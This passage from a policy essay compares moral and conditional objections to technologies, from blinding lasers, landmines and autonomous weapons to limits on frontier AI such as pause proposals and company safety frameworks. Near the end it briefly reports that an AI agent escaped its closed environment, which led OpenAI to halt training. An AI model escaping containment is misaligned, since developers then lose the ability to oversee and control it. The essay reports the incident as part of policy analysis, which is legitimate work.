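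Readers of the moral message offered slightly less than readers of the neutral text (an effect of 0.16), and readers of the practical message offered about the same as readers of the neutral text. The two messages differed by only about 0.10, and the published test compared each one only with the neutral text. The game is therefore weak evidence that switching from moral to practical wording would make people more flexible.

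Questions about other people's behaviour gave somewhat better evidence. Participants read about two mayoral candidates who shared their view of the algorithm. One would reject any unwelcome proposal, while the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Readers of the moral message supported the unyielding candidate more than readers of the practical message did (*d* = 0.16). They were also less willing to work with a manager who made concessions (*d* = 0.25). But the two groups did not differ reliably in their support for the conciliatory candidate.

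Participants answered right after reading a single message, so the results do not show how long the effects last. Few people had strong political loyalties on hiring algorithms, so the results may not apply to issues on which parties have already taken sides.

### Moral wording with conditional grounds

The moral messages in these experiments were about harm and unfairness. An objection to an algorithm because it discriminates is conditional, since an algorithm that did not discriminate would be acceptable. An objection to high costs is also conditional. Kodapanakkal and colleagues therefore compared two wordings of conditional objections. They did not test the categorical objection that a machine should never judge a job applicant, however fairly it does so.

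The message about liberty came closest to a categorical objection, since someone might consider constant surveillance a violation of freedom even if nobody misused the recordings. It raised moral conviction by 0.16, less than the 0.24 for the message about harm in the same experiment. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not design the messages to test categorical against conditional objections, but it does not support the idea that categorical objections harden opinion more than conditional ones.

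Campaigners against landmines expressed a conditional objection in strongly moral language. If the experimental results apply to them, their campaign should have hardened opinion too. Critics who want campaigners to drop categorical objections for the sake of compromise cannot rely on this study, because it would count equally against emotional appeals about civilian casualties.

### Opponents whom no benefit would move

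Other researchers have looked for categorical objections in the general public. They ask people whether they would oppose a technology no matter how large its benefits or how small its risks, and call those who say yes absolutist opponents.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans in 2013 about genetically engineering plants and animals. They counted an opponent as an absolutist if that person agreed that it should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opposed and 46% were absolutists, which means that 71% of opponents were absolutists.

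Participants also judged whether allowing a little was as wrong as allowing twice as much, and whether the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. Four-fifths gave the same answer to these questions as to the one about benefits and risks. Absolutists were more disgusted than other opponents when they imagined someone eating modified food.

*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), a later survey, found that absolutists made up 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France. Absolutists were more willing than other opponents to take part in activism, so they are likely to make up a larger share of a campaign's members than of the public it recruits from.

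In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans similar questions about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use. Most of those opponents rejected it regardless of its consequences or extent, and thought it wrong everywhere. If just over half of opponents are absolutists, they make up between 3% and 22% of the public, depending on the use, which is far below the share for modified food. The pattern may not hold for every use. In an early version of the study, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI) of the four uses tested.

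People with moral objections to AI typically gave practical reasons when they explained their opposition. A company that fixed the practical problems they mentioned might find that they still objected. Campaigners often do the reverse and express conditional objections in moral terms.

### Doubts about the absolutist question

The same 2013 survey of Americans shows how easily people choose the absolutist answer. In it, 72% were absolutist opponents of fishing that kills dolphins, though the objection is plainly to a harm. Most of these people would presumably accept a method that caught the same fish and spared the dolphins, but the question described the practice by its harm and did not allow for a technical fix.

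In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argue that the survey found only "empty absolutism". In their reanalysis, the perceived harm of modified food explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgements as disgust did. The original researchers dispute that figure. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* likewise attributes opposition to beliefs that the food is unsafe and of doubtful value.

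People who oppose modified food because they think it is dangerous may not take seriously an instruction to imagine that the risks are minor. A correlation between perceived harm and opposition doesn't show that the perceived harm causes the opposition, because people who already think something is wrong may also be quicker to believe that it is dangerous. A better test would be to persuade opponents that the risks have fallen and then ask whether they still object.

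People may also object to the question itself. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene-edited crops, draws on research into "taboo trade-offs", choices that people find so repugnant that they refuse to weigh the two sides. On this reading, someone who agrees that no benefit could justify a practice may be protesting at being asked to make such a trade-off, and might still accept the practice for a particular benefit in a real case.

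People's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence about when they would change their minds on an AI use, and almost nobody answered that they never would. The format may have distorted the results, since people usually complete a sentence when asked to. Participants gave rule-based reasons more often for the uses they liked least. They did so 30% of the time for an AI schoolteacher, whereas over 90% of their reasoning about an AI that provides IT support was cost-benefit. People seem able to reason in either way, so a survey that offers only one will make that kind of reasoning look common.

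### Five qualities behind the average judgement

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that most opponents are absolutists. The researchers asked 589 Americans whether each of 100 ways to use or treat AI was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The same people then rated how acceptable each one was. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 out of 7 for letting an AI decide on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

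When the researchers predicted each item's average acceptability from the other 99, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation between items. Some of that accuracy may come from people calling a use risky because they already disliked it, so they recalculated the qualities by giving equal weight to people who found a use acceptable and people who did not. In this stricter check, the qualities explained 46.6% of the variation.

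Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variance in the main analysis, so much of the public's judgement looks conditional. But adding dishonesty and unnaturalness improved the prediction considerably. These are not obviously harms, and making an AI companion safer, for example, would not make it natural. For uses by organisations, unnaturalness counted for more than risk. With the other qualities held constant, a use that everyone called unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than one that nobody did, compared with a difference of about 1.6 points for risk.

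The study is also compatible with many opponents being absolutists. It explains why the average person accepts one use more than another, but not how firmly anyone rejects a particular use. Differences between the uses accounted for only 37% of the variation in individual ratings. Someone could reject AI judges because they seem unaccountable and also insist that no benefit would make them acceptable, which would fit both the five qualities and the absolutist answer.

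Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who object to one use of AI tend to object to others, as if they had a single general attitude. Objections can still be much more common for some uses than for others, just as some exams are harder for everyone even when the same students do better in all of them.

### Whether absolutists change their minds

An absolutist, who agrees that no benefit would justify a technology, could still consistently be persuaded by a moral argument, for instance that refusing a modified crop also wrongs the people it would feed.

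*In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 presentation by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reports that between 9% and 31% of absolutists changed their minds after reading a counter-argument a few lines long, depending on which one they read. The researchers concluded that moral counter-arguments in particular were effective. Some of the change may be noise, since 56 of the 859 participants in the 2013 survey gave contradictory answers to consecutive questions.

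In a longer follow-up, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested participants' behaviour 75 and 573 days after their surveys, with a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who had earlier expressed stronger moral opposition used AI less. Each increase of one standard deviation in the moral score went with a 42% decrease in use.

People therefore acted on their survey answers even when it meant giving up a benefit. Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in the summary of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), that moralisation "makes a person ignore evidence". The follow-up does not establish this, because it measured whether people avoided AI but did not first give them new evidence about its risks. A vegetarian who turns down a free steak is also acting consistently with her views, but her refusal does not show that she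 has ignored evidence about beef.

A person can refuse to use a technology without wanting to ban it for others, or use it daily and still support a ban. The study is better evidence of whether people with moral objections will become customers than of whether they would accept a partial rule.

The absolutist answer thus predicts conduct fairly well while circumstances stay the same. But no study described here has followed absolutist opponents of a technology while its risks actually fell, so a campaign can't assume that supporters who call their opposition unconditional would stay after a technical fix.

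### Weapons that make fewer errors

Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer to that test because researchers have varied how well the weapon performs. They are also relevant to the claim that these weapons offend the public conscience, which campaigners support with polls showing that majorities oppose the weapons.

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, objected in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that such polls presented the weapons without context. In two survey experiments, he described different circumstances to different groups of Americans. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and the prospect of protecting American troops also increased support. For many respondents, opposition depended on what the weapons would do and who else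 would have them.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three objections to autonomous weapons: that they make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for those mistakes, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. They found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether an autonomous weapon was more or less prone to error than one operated by people. They found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

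This is awkward for campaigners who want to put dignity first. Many respondents may feel that killing by machine is worse but still accept it when it prevents enough mistakes. They would then hold the intermediate position rather than a categorical objection. In the earlier worked example, they would be giving fairly little weight to the extra wrong of a death by machine.

But the result also supports the warning about technical fixes, because people who dislike autonomous weapons largely because they seem unreliable may drop their opposition when errors become rarer. The experiments measured opinions of a machine that the researchers had described as accurate. In a real dispute, people would first have to believe the army or company that claimed the machine was accurate.

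Neither experiment compared the effects of dignity and error arguments in campaigns lasting several years. People who first meet the dignity argument in a survey might respond differently after hearing it from soldiers, clergy or friends. The results show what moves opinion now, which campaigners may hope to change.

### Whether a radical faction helps a moderate one

Some campaigners defend extreme demands by arguing that they make moderate ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants in two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements.

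Participants read about a moderate faction and another faction in the same movement. The researchers varied the other faction's agenda and tactics but always described the moderate faction the same way. When the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

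The second finding matters more than the first for disputes over categorical objections and total bans, because demanding a total ban, or calling a technology wrong in itself, is part of a group's agenda. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that making such demands peacefully will raise public support for a partial rule.

The results also do not show that radical tactics help a movement overall. Earlier experiments had found that extreme protest reduces public support for the people who use it, and participants in this study did not experience the consequences of property damage. A government might also respond by restricting protest or refusing to meet any of the factions. The benefit also depends on people being able to tell the factions apart, which is harder when the same organisation asks for a total ban in its slogans and a partial one in its policy papers.

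### From survey respondents to treaty negotiators

Diplomats differ from survey respondents in almost every way that matters to these experiments. Respondents give their own opinion after a few minutes' reading, whereas diplomats follow instructions that ministries write after consulting armed forces, lawyers and industry. Diplomats also expect to meet the same opponents again. A delegation without instructions to accept negotiations has to refuse them, even if the other side has persuaded every member.

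Players in the compromise game also had only one issue to settle, so they could not offer a concession on another issue in return. In real negotiations, governments can trade a concession on definitions for a later deadline, or accept a weak text and record their objections, as several did with the laser protocol. Moral conviction could make such bargains harder, but an effect of 0.16 in a single anonymous game does not show how much harder.

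Public opinion can still influence negotiators through elected politicians, such as the members of Congress who supported the laser ban in 1995. If moral messages make voters prefer candidates who refuse concessions, as Kodapanakkal and colleagues found, politicians who want a partial rule may fear that signing one will lose them those voters. The same messages might also make voters care enough to put the issue on the agenda, since other research links moral conviction to political engagement. For a campaign that has no treaty to compromise over, getting the issue on the agenda may matter more than the risk that voters will oppose concessions.

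Almost all the evidence on moral messages and autonomous weapons comes from Americans, but a rule negotiated by consensus needs the agreement of governments whose citizens were not sampled. Public support also matters less where officials do not answer to voters. Even in a democracy, a majority that opposes autonomous weapons in a poll may change its mind on learning that a rival is building them, and defence ministries tend to assume that a rival is doing so.

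## Whether the argument or the technology decided the outcome

The technology, the argument and the forum all differed between the five historical cases, whereas an experimenter can change the message and keep the technology the same. The entries on value below are judgements, and governments still dispute some of them.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Human cloning | Heritable genome editing | Autonomous weapons |
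|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground** | Mainly categorical | Conditional | Both | Both | Both |
| **Scope demanded** | Lasers designed to blind | All anti-personnel mines | Reproductive cloning, or all cloning | All clinical use, permanently or for a time | Total ban, later two tiers |
| **Military or commercial value** | Low | Modest and disputed | Low for copying people, possibly high for research | Low so far, but could rise | High |
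| **Ease of definition** | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Fairly easy, except for mitochondrial donation | Hard |
| **Visible victims** | Few | Thousands | None | Three children, harm unknown | Hard to identify |
| **Forum** | CCW, by consensus | Separate conference, with voting | UN General Assembly | National parliaments, Council of Europe | CCW, by consensus |
| **Result** | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997, without the largest military powers | Non-binding declaration in 2005, many national bans | Prohibitions in 75 of 106 countries, a few with exceptions | Two years to draft an instrument |
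| **Survival under pressure** | Little pressure yet | Five members left in 2025 and 2026 | Little pressure yet | One known experiment, in 2018 | No rule to test |

The kind of objection does not predict the result. Campaigners won the ban on blinding lasers with a mainly categorical objection and the ban on landmines with a conditional one, but both kinds of objection together have not yet produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. A technology's usefulness fits the results for these three weapons better, since governments banned the two that armies could most easily do without. But it fits the result for cloning badly, because governments failed to conclude a treaty against reproductive cloning even though almost nobody had a use for it.

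### Matching the argument to the technology

In their 2020 comparison of lasers, mines and autonomous weapons, Rosert and Sauer drew on research into how campaigners persuade governments to accept new norms. They sorted each campaign's choices into issue, actors and institution. "Issue" covers how campaigners describe the problem, ideally in simple, emotional terms that connect it to rules governments already accept. The actors include "gatekeepers" such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, whose attention largely determines which causes other groups take up. The institution is the forum, which campaigners can accept, try to reform or leave.

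The campaign against autonomous weapons did about as well as the earlier ones in the actors it brought together, with 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020. Its weaknesses were in the issue and the institution. Blinding lasers and mines each cause a characteristic injury, but an autonomous weapon can fire the same shell as a soldier and leave the same wound. The name "killer robots" attracted the press but made the weapons sound like science fiction, which let opponents call the talks premature.

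Earlier researchers had asked whether an argument suited its audience and the norms of the time. Rosert and Sauer concluded that an argument must also suit the technology. This is a useful correction, but it makes an argument's effect even harder to separate from the technology's.

Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the causes of success. Sauer also has a stake in the issue as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that was warning about these weapons before the campaign began. But the article criticises the campaign's strategy, so his membership is more a reason to check its assumptions than to suspect it of favouring the campaign.

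### Their advice and the years after 2020

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to stress human dignity, to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban, and to challenge the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus.

The advice on human control has held up best. By 2025 governments were working on a draft centred on human judgement and control, and 42 of them were ready to negotiate on it. Little of the credit belongs to the article, because the campaign had already begun to adopt the idea in a 2019 working paper. The campaign also kept its demand for prohibitions and added the duty to maintain human control.

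The dignity argument has been less successful in the negotiations. The chair's draft did not forbid weapons that target people, and in September 2026 American and Russian diplomats had references to ethics removed. Rosert and Sauer had expected the ethical argument to provoke a stronger public reaction, but later experiments by Rosendorf and colleagues found only limited evidence that concern for dignity drives opposition. Campaigners never dropped their other arguments, so nobody knows how a campaign that put dignity first would have fared.

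The CCW's members still decide by consensus. Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority but cannot bind governments to a weapons rule. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a campaigners' guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that the Assembly held informal consultations in May 2025 but did not agree to a second round in 2026. It also reports that in December 2025 the Assembly voted by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask the CCW's members to finish discussing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

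In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against moving negotiations out of the CCW, partly because research suggested that a norm spreads quickly only once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. The campaign's generous count of 98 states in November 2026 is well above 65, which is a third of the UN's members. The threshold is also not firm, since only 25 states had backed a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and a treaty followed in 2008. Several European middle powers were among the early supporters, and Norway was willing to lead. Rosert and Sauer found no such leader on autonomous weapons.

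### The case that usefulness decides

The rival explanation is that governments give up weapons they hardly need or can easily replace, whatever anyone says about them. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) supports much of this explanation with a history of weapons law from poison to nuclear bombs. Watts identifies six traits that affect whether governments will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds with standard methods, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. He thinks effectiveness may matter most.

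Incendiary weapons and poison gas both cause terrible suffering, and campaigners fought hard against both. Armies may still lawfully use fire against soldiers in bunkers and trenches, whom few other weapons can reach. Gas is slower and can blow back on the side that releases it. It did not win the First World War for either side, and governments restricted it soon afterwards and later banned it completely. If the horror of a weapon decided whether it was banned, the law should treat these two much more alike.

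Rebecca Crootof, another law professor, reasons similarly about lasers in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). Crootof argues that governments knew exactly what they were giving up when they banned blinding lasers, and that it was very little. Their armies could still use lasers to aim weapons, even if someone went blind as a side effect, and could often use a dazzler, which impairs vision only temporarily, instead of a blinding laser. They could even build lasers that kill, and Crootof calls this distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre". The distinction is less bizarre under the rule against unnecessary suffering, but that rule itself makes a weapon's legality depend on its military usefulness.

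Crootof combines her findings with those of Watts to list twelve features that favour a ban. Among them are that the weapon is ineffective, that other means can achieve the same end, that the rule is clear and narrow, and that others can detect violations. In her judgement, only one feature, an active public campaign, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can work where a person would not survive or could not react in time, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a machine or its operator had chosen a target.

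In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) distinguish between whether governments want a restriction and whether they can make it work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value, which counts most, against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, danger to civilians and the risk of setting off a crisis or an arms race. A workable rule also needs a clear line, limits that armies can obey in battle, a way to check that others comply, and as few essential participants as possible. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to limit submarines and the bombing of cities, and they showed some restraint when war began, until commanders found the limits impractical. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in battle more than foreign disapproval does.

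The availability of better alternatives may also explain the mine ban, which looks like the best evidence for the power of campaigning. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, argue that by the 1990s newer technologies protected borders and slowed troops better than mines did, with Korea a possible exception. Opposition from the major armed forces was therefore fairly weak. Horowitz and Macdonald expected governments to be wary of renouncing autonomous weapons before knowing what the weapons could do. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, likewise found that uncertainty about their effectiveness made a widely ratified agreement unlikely in the near future.

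These forecasts have been right so far, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But Crootof also expected trouble over definitions, as did Horowitz and Macdonald, so the forecasts' accuracy does not show that military value was the cause.

The same reasoning explains much of what happened later, and in cases that didn't involve weapons. Five governments left the mine treaty when a war on their borders made mines look useful again. Banning heritable genome editing also means giving up little as long as hardly anyone needs the technique.

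### How campaigns changed estimates of usefulness

The best reply is that military value is partly a matter of opinion, which campaigners can change. According to Rosert and Sauer, armies regarded mines as efficient, effective and indispensable before the campaign. Horowitz and Macdonald describe weapons that newer technology had already overtaken. Both accounts can be true if officers were slow to revise their views. An army has little reason to re-examine a cheap weapon it already owns. The ICRC's study and the retired commanders who opposed mines gave governments a reason to do so.

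Watts concedes part of this point. Mines were effective and many armies used them, which normally makes governments resist regulation, yet "patient and persistent lobbying" overcame the resistance. Scharre and Lamberth also reject the view that governments can ban only useless weapons.

The American reversal on blinding lasers helps separate the effect of the argument from that of the technology because it took only nine months, too little time for the lasers to have become much less useful. The most likely explanation is that the campaign forced officials to ask whether they needed the weapon, and they could give it up because few officers thought they did.

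Campaigners have had far less success when armies are confident of a weapon's value. Watts points out that governments with nuclear weapons have refused any specific law-of-war limit on using them, despite the prospect of human annihilation. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not led those governments to disarm.

A weapon's usefulness can also be a reason to ban it. According to Scharre and Lamberth, a government weighs what it would gain from a weapon against what it would suffer if its enemies had it. A cheap and powerful weapon may help a weaker enemy more than a strong army. The ICRC made this argument when it warned that blinding lasers would spread. The argument works only if each government can tell whether the others are complying, and the difficulty of checking this is a serious obstacle to banning autonomous weapons.

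The value explanation also has a weakness, because analysts usually judge a weapon's usefulness after they know whether governments banned it. If every banned weapon counts as one that armies didn't need, no case can contradict the explanation. Long lists of features are also hard to test with so few cases. Crootof's twelve features can combine in 4,096 ways, and Watts's history covers only 13 kinds of weapon.

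How easy a technology is to define can also depend on whether governments want to ban it. Horowitz and Macdonald note that governments agreed to ban mines first and settled the definition later. The shared wish for a ban clearly helped to produce that definition. Horowitz and Macdonald thought, however, that autonomous weapons would need a definition first because the category is so broad.

### What campaigners now advise

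The Harvard guide, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 14 campaigners from three global campaigns, six other organisations and a think tank. These campaigners had less money and faced governments that used the war in Ukraine to justify rearmament. The International Human Rights Clinic wants campaigners to keep their humanitarian purpose but warns that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade policymakers or the public.

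It first advises campaigners to offer hope by pointing to results, such as the 32 members of the mine treaty that have finished clearing their land, and by explaining that treaties usually come in small steps. It also recommends appealing to national interests, since a ban can keep a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal and so protect a country's own soldiers and civilians. Appeals should fit the country, for example by reminding Canada and Norway that they led the processes that banned mines and cluster munitions.

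The guide recommends that campaigners explain whether a procedural rule or a particular government is responsible when talks stall, so that people do not conclude the whole approach has failed. It also recommends spending more effort on officials in national capitals, where governments decide what their diplomats may accept.

The guide does not recommend dignity as a theme for messages, although it still lists ethical risks among the reasons for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The appeals to security are conditional, since a government could reject them if it expected to gain more from a weapon than its enemies would. Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots told the interviewers that states know it is "in their best interest to be perceived as preventing human suffering". If she is right, a moral argument can influence a government that does not believe it but cares about its reputation.

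The guide reports what experienced people believe and does not test any of the messages. Its emphasis on interests nevertheless resembles Scharre and Lamberth's view of what governments weigh, and differs from the advice to put dignity first.

### Patterns that survive the rival explanation

A dispute over scope can prevent a treaty against a technology even when nobody wants to keep it. Britain refused a total ban on cloning because research cloning might have medical value, but that does not explain why supporters of a total ban refused a treaty against reproductive cloning alone.

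Campaigns also affect when governments act. Low military value made the laser ban possible without making it happen.

Both successful weapons campaigns argued that the weapon was of limited use as well as cruel or indiscriminate. We would also expect this if the technology decided the outcome, because it is easier to claim that a weapon has limited use when that is true. But the use of this argument counts against the idea that moral condemnation was enough in either case. Opponents of autonomous weapons cannot easily argue that the weapons are useless, though they can argue that every country would be safer if its rivals did not have them. That argument depends on some way of checking whether rivals have them.

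A treaty can survive a rise in the value of the weapon it bans. Norway and Finland both border Russia, but only Norway stayed in the mine ban. It is unknown whether a categorical objection would have kept more countries in. The mine ban rested on a conditional objection, and it is the only rule in the table that has faced a war that made the forbidden weapon look useful, so there is no categorical ban to compare it with.

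## Frontier AI: what limits are demanded and on what grounds

Campaigners who want strict limits on frontier AI mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They think its developers could lose control of it and that it might then kill everyone. Few argue that building a safe superintelligence would be wrong, so their objections are usually conditional, even when they demand a total ban.

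In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, and the institute's Statement on Superintelligence a month later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged an international treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans certain practices outright. Companies have also set conditions for themselves, as in OpenAI's preparedness framework. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed new limits, as did *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

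| | Ground | Scope | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter (2023)** | Mainly conditional | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| **Red Lines call (2025)** | Both, depending on the line | Particular uses and behaviours | None stated |
| **Statement on Superintelligence (2025)** | Conditional, plus public consent | All development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
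| **Yudkowsky and Soares (2025)** | Conditional | Large training runs and much AI research | Development no longer threatens extinction |
| **EU AI Act, Article 5 (2024)** | Both | A short list of practices | None |
| **OpenAI's preparedness framework** | Conditional | Systems without adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards |
| **Altman and Brockman (2026)** | Categorical about surrendering control, otherwise conditional | Capabilities beyond successive thresholds | Proof of safeguards at each threshold |
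| **Amodei (2026)** | Conditional | The pace of frontier development | Safeguards that outside evaluators confirm |

### Strict rules on conditional grounds

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It said powerful systems should be developed only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

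The laboratories did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for clues to later dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because current models can teach researchers a great deal. Someone with a conditional objection can consistently change sides in this way, in either direction.

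Signatories of the Red Lines call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. They left the list to negotiators but gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without human approval. They justified the agreement as a way of preventing "universally unacceptable risks", although the term "red line" sounds categorical and an objection to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons could be categorical. Their examples concern particular uses and behaviours, and would not by themselves forbid superintelligence.

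The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, together with "strong public buy-in". This is a moratorium without a fixed term, like some of those proposed for embryo editing. It would ban all development of superintelligence while it lasted, but a signatory concerned only with safety would have to accept superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe.

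Yudkowsky and Soares demand more than anyone else in the table. They want governments to put advanced AI chips under international supervision, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, and would accept military strikes on data centres that break the rules. Yet they predict extinction from a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", so a sufficiently different technique could remove their objection, though they don't expect one soon.

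Article 5 of the EU AI Act is much narrower and more categorical. The version adopted in 2024 bans eight practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The preamble condemns them as contrary to human dignity and other European values. But the article bans manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and it lets police use real-time facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack. None of the eight bans stops a company from training a more capable model.

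### Control, consent and replacement

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would give up on superintelligence if building it meant surrendering human control of the future. This commitment is categorical because, under it, no benefit would justify the surrender. But it rules out only superintelligence built at the expense of human control. It does not settle how large a risk of losing control is tolerable, so a laboratory that put the risk at 1% could go ahead and say that it had not surrendered control.

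A public dispute that month showed how hard it is to define the surrender. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's account, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will. He wanted AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

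Amodei's distinction is sensible, but many decisions fall between driving and governing. An AI that runs a power grid or sets a central bank's interest rate would both complete a task and exercise power over millions of people. Drafters of a rule against surrendering control have to specify which of these uses it forbids. Negotiators on autonomous weapons have spent years on the same problem for a much smaller set of machines.

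The demand for public consent is different in kind, because making superintelligence safe would not satisfy it. The 2023 letter said that decisions about developing such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the world's population should decide the limits of AI systems democratically, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. Someone who demands consent considers it wrong to build superintelligence without the public's permission, whatever the effects. This is a categorical objection to how companies proceed, so a vote could resolve it. The Statement doesn't specify whether a poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum would count, or whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else.

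The remaining objection is to replacing people. The 2023 letter asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". In 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", as The Decoder reported. If work has a value that no income or leisure can replace, this objection is categorical. But Altman and Pachocki also said such a future would be unfulfilling, which is a prediction about how people would feel and could be wrong. They object only to complete automation. In the same post, they expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working alongside its researchers.

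### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company's safety framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

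Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

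Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, welcomed the greater openness. But he saw the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and he worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" also cited the decision.

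Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but the company could already have made it in 2023, when it promised to pause. An unconditional promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company that has much to lose by pausing. Anthropic abandoned its promise in expectation of such pressure, before it had ever publicly invoked the promise to stop a training run.

Companies sometimes slow down without such a promise. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. By its own account, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, because an agent had escaped its closed environment. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window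 is open. We need to act*, describes OpenAI's preparedness framework as requiring the company to slow or stop when safeguards fall short. However, the April 2025 version let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the trouble with measuring them

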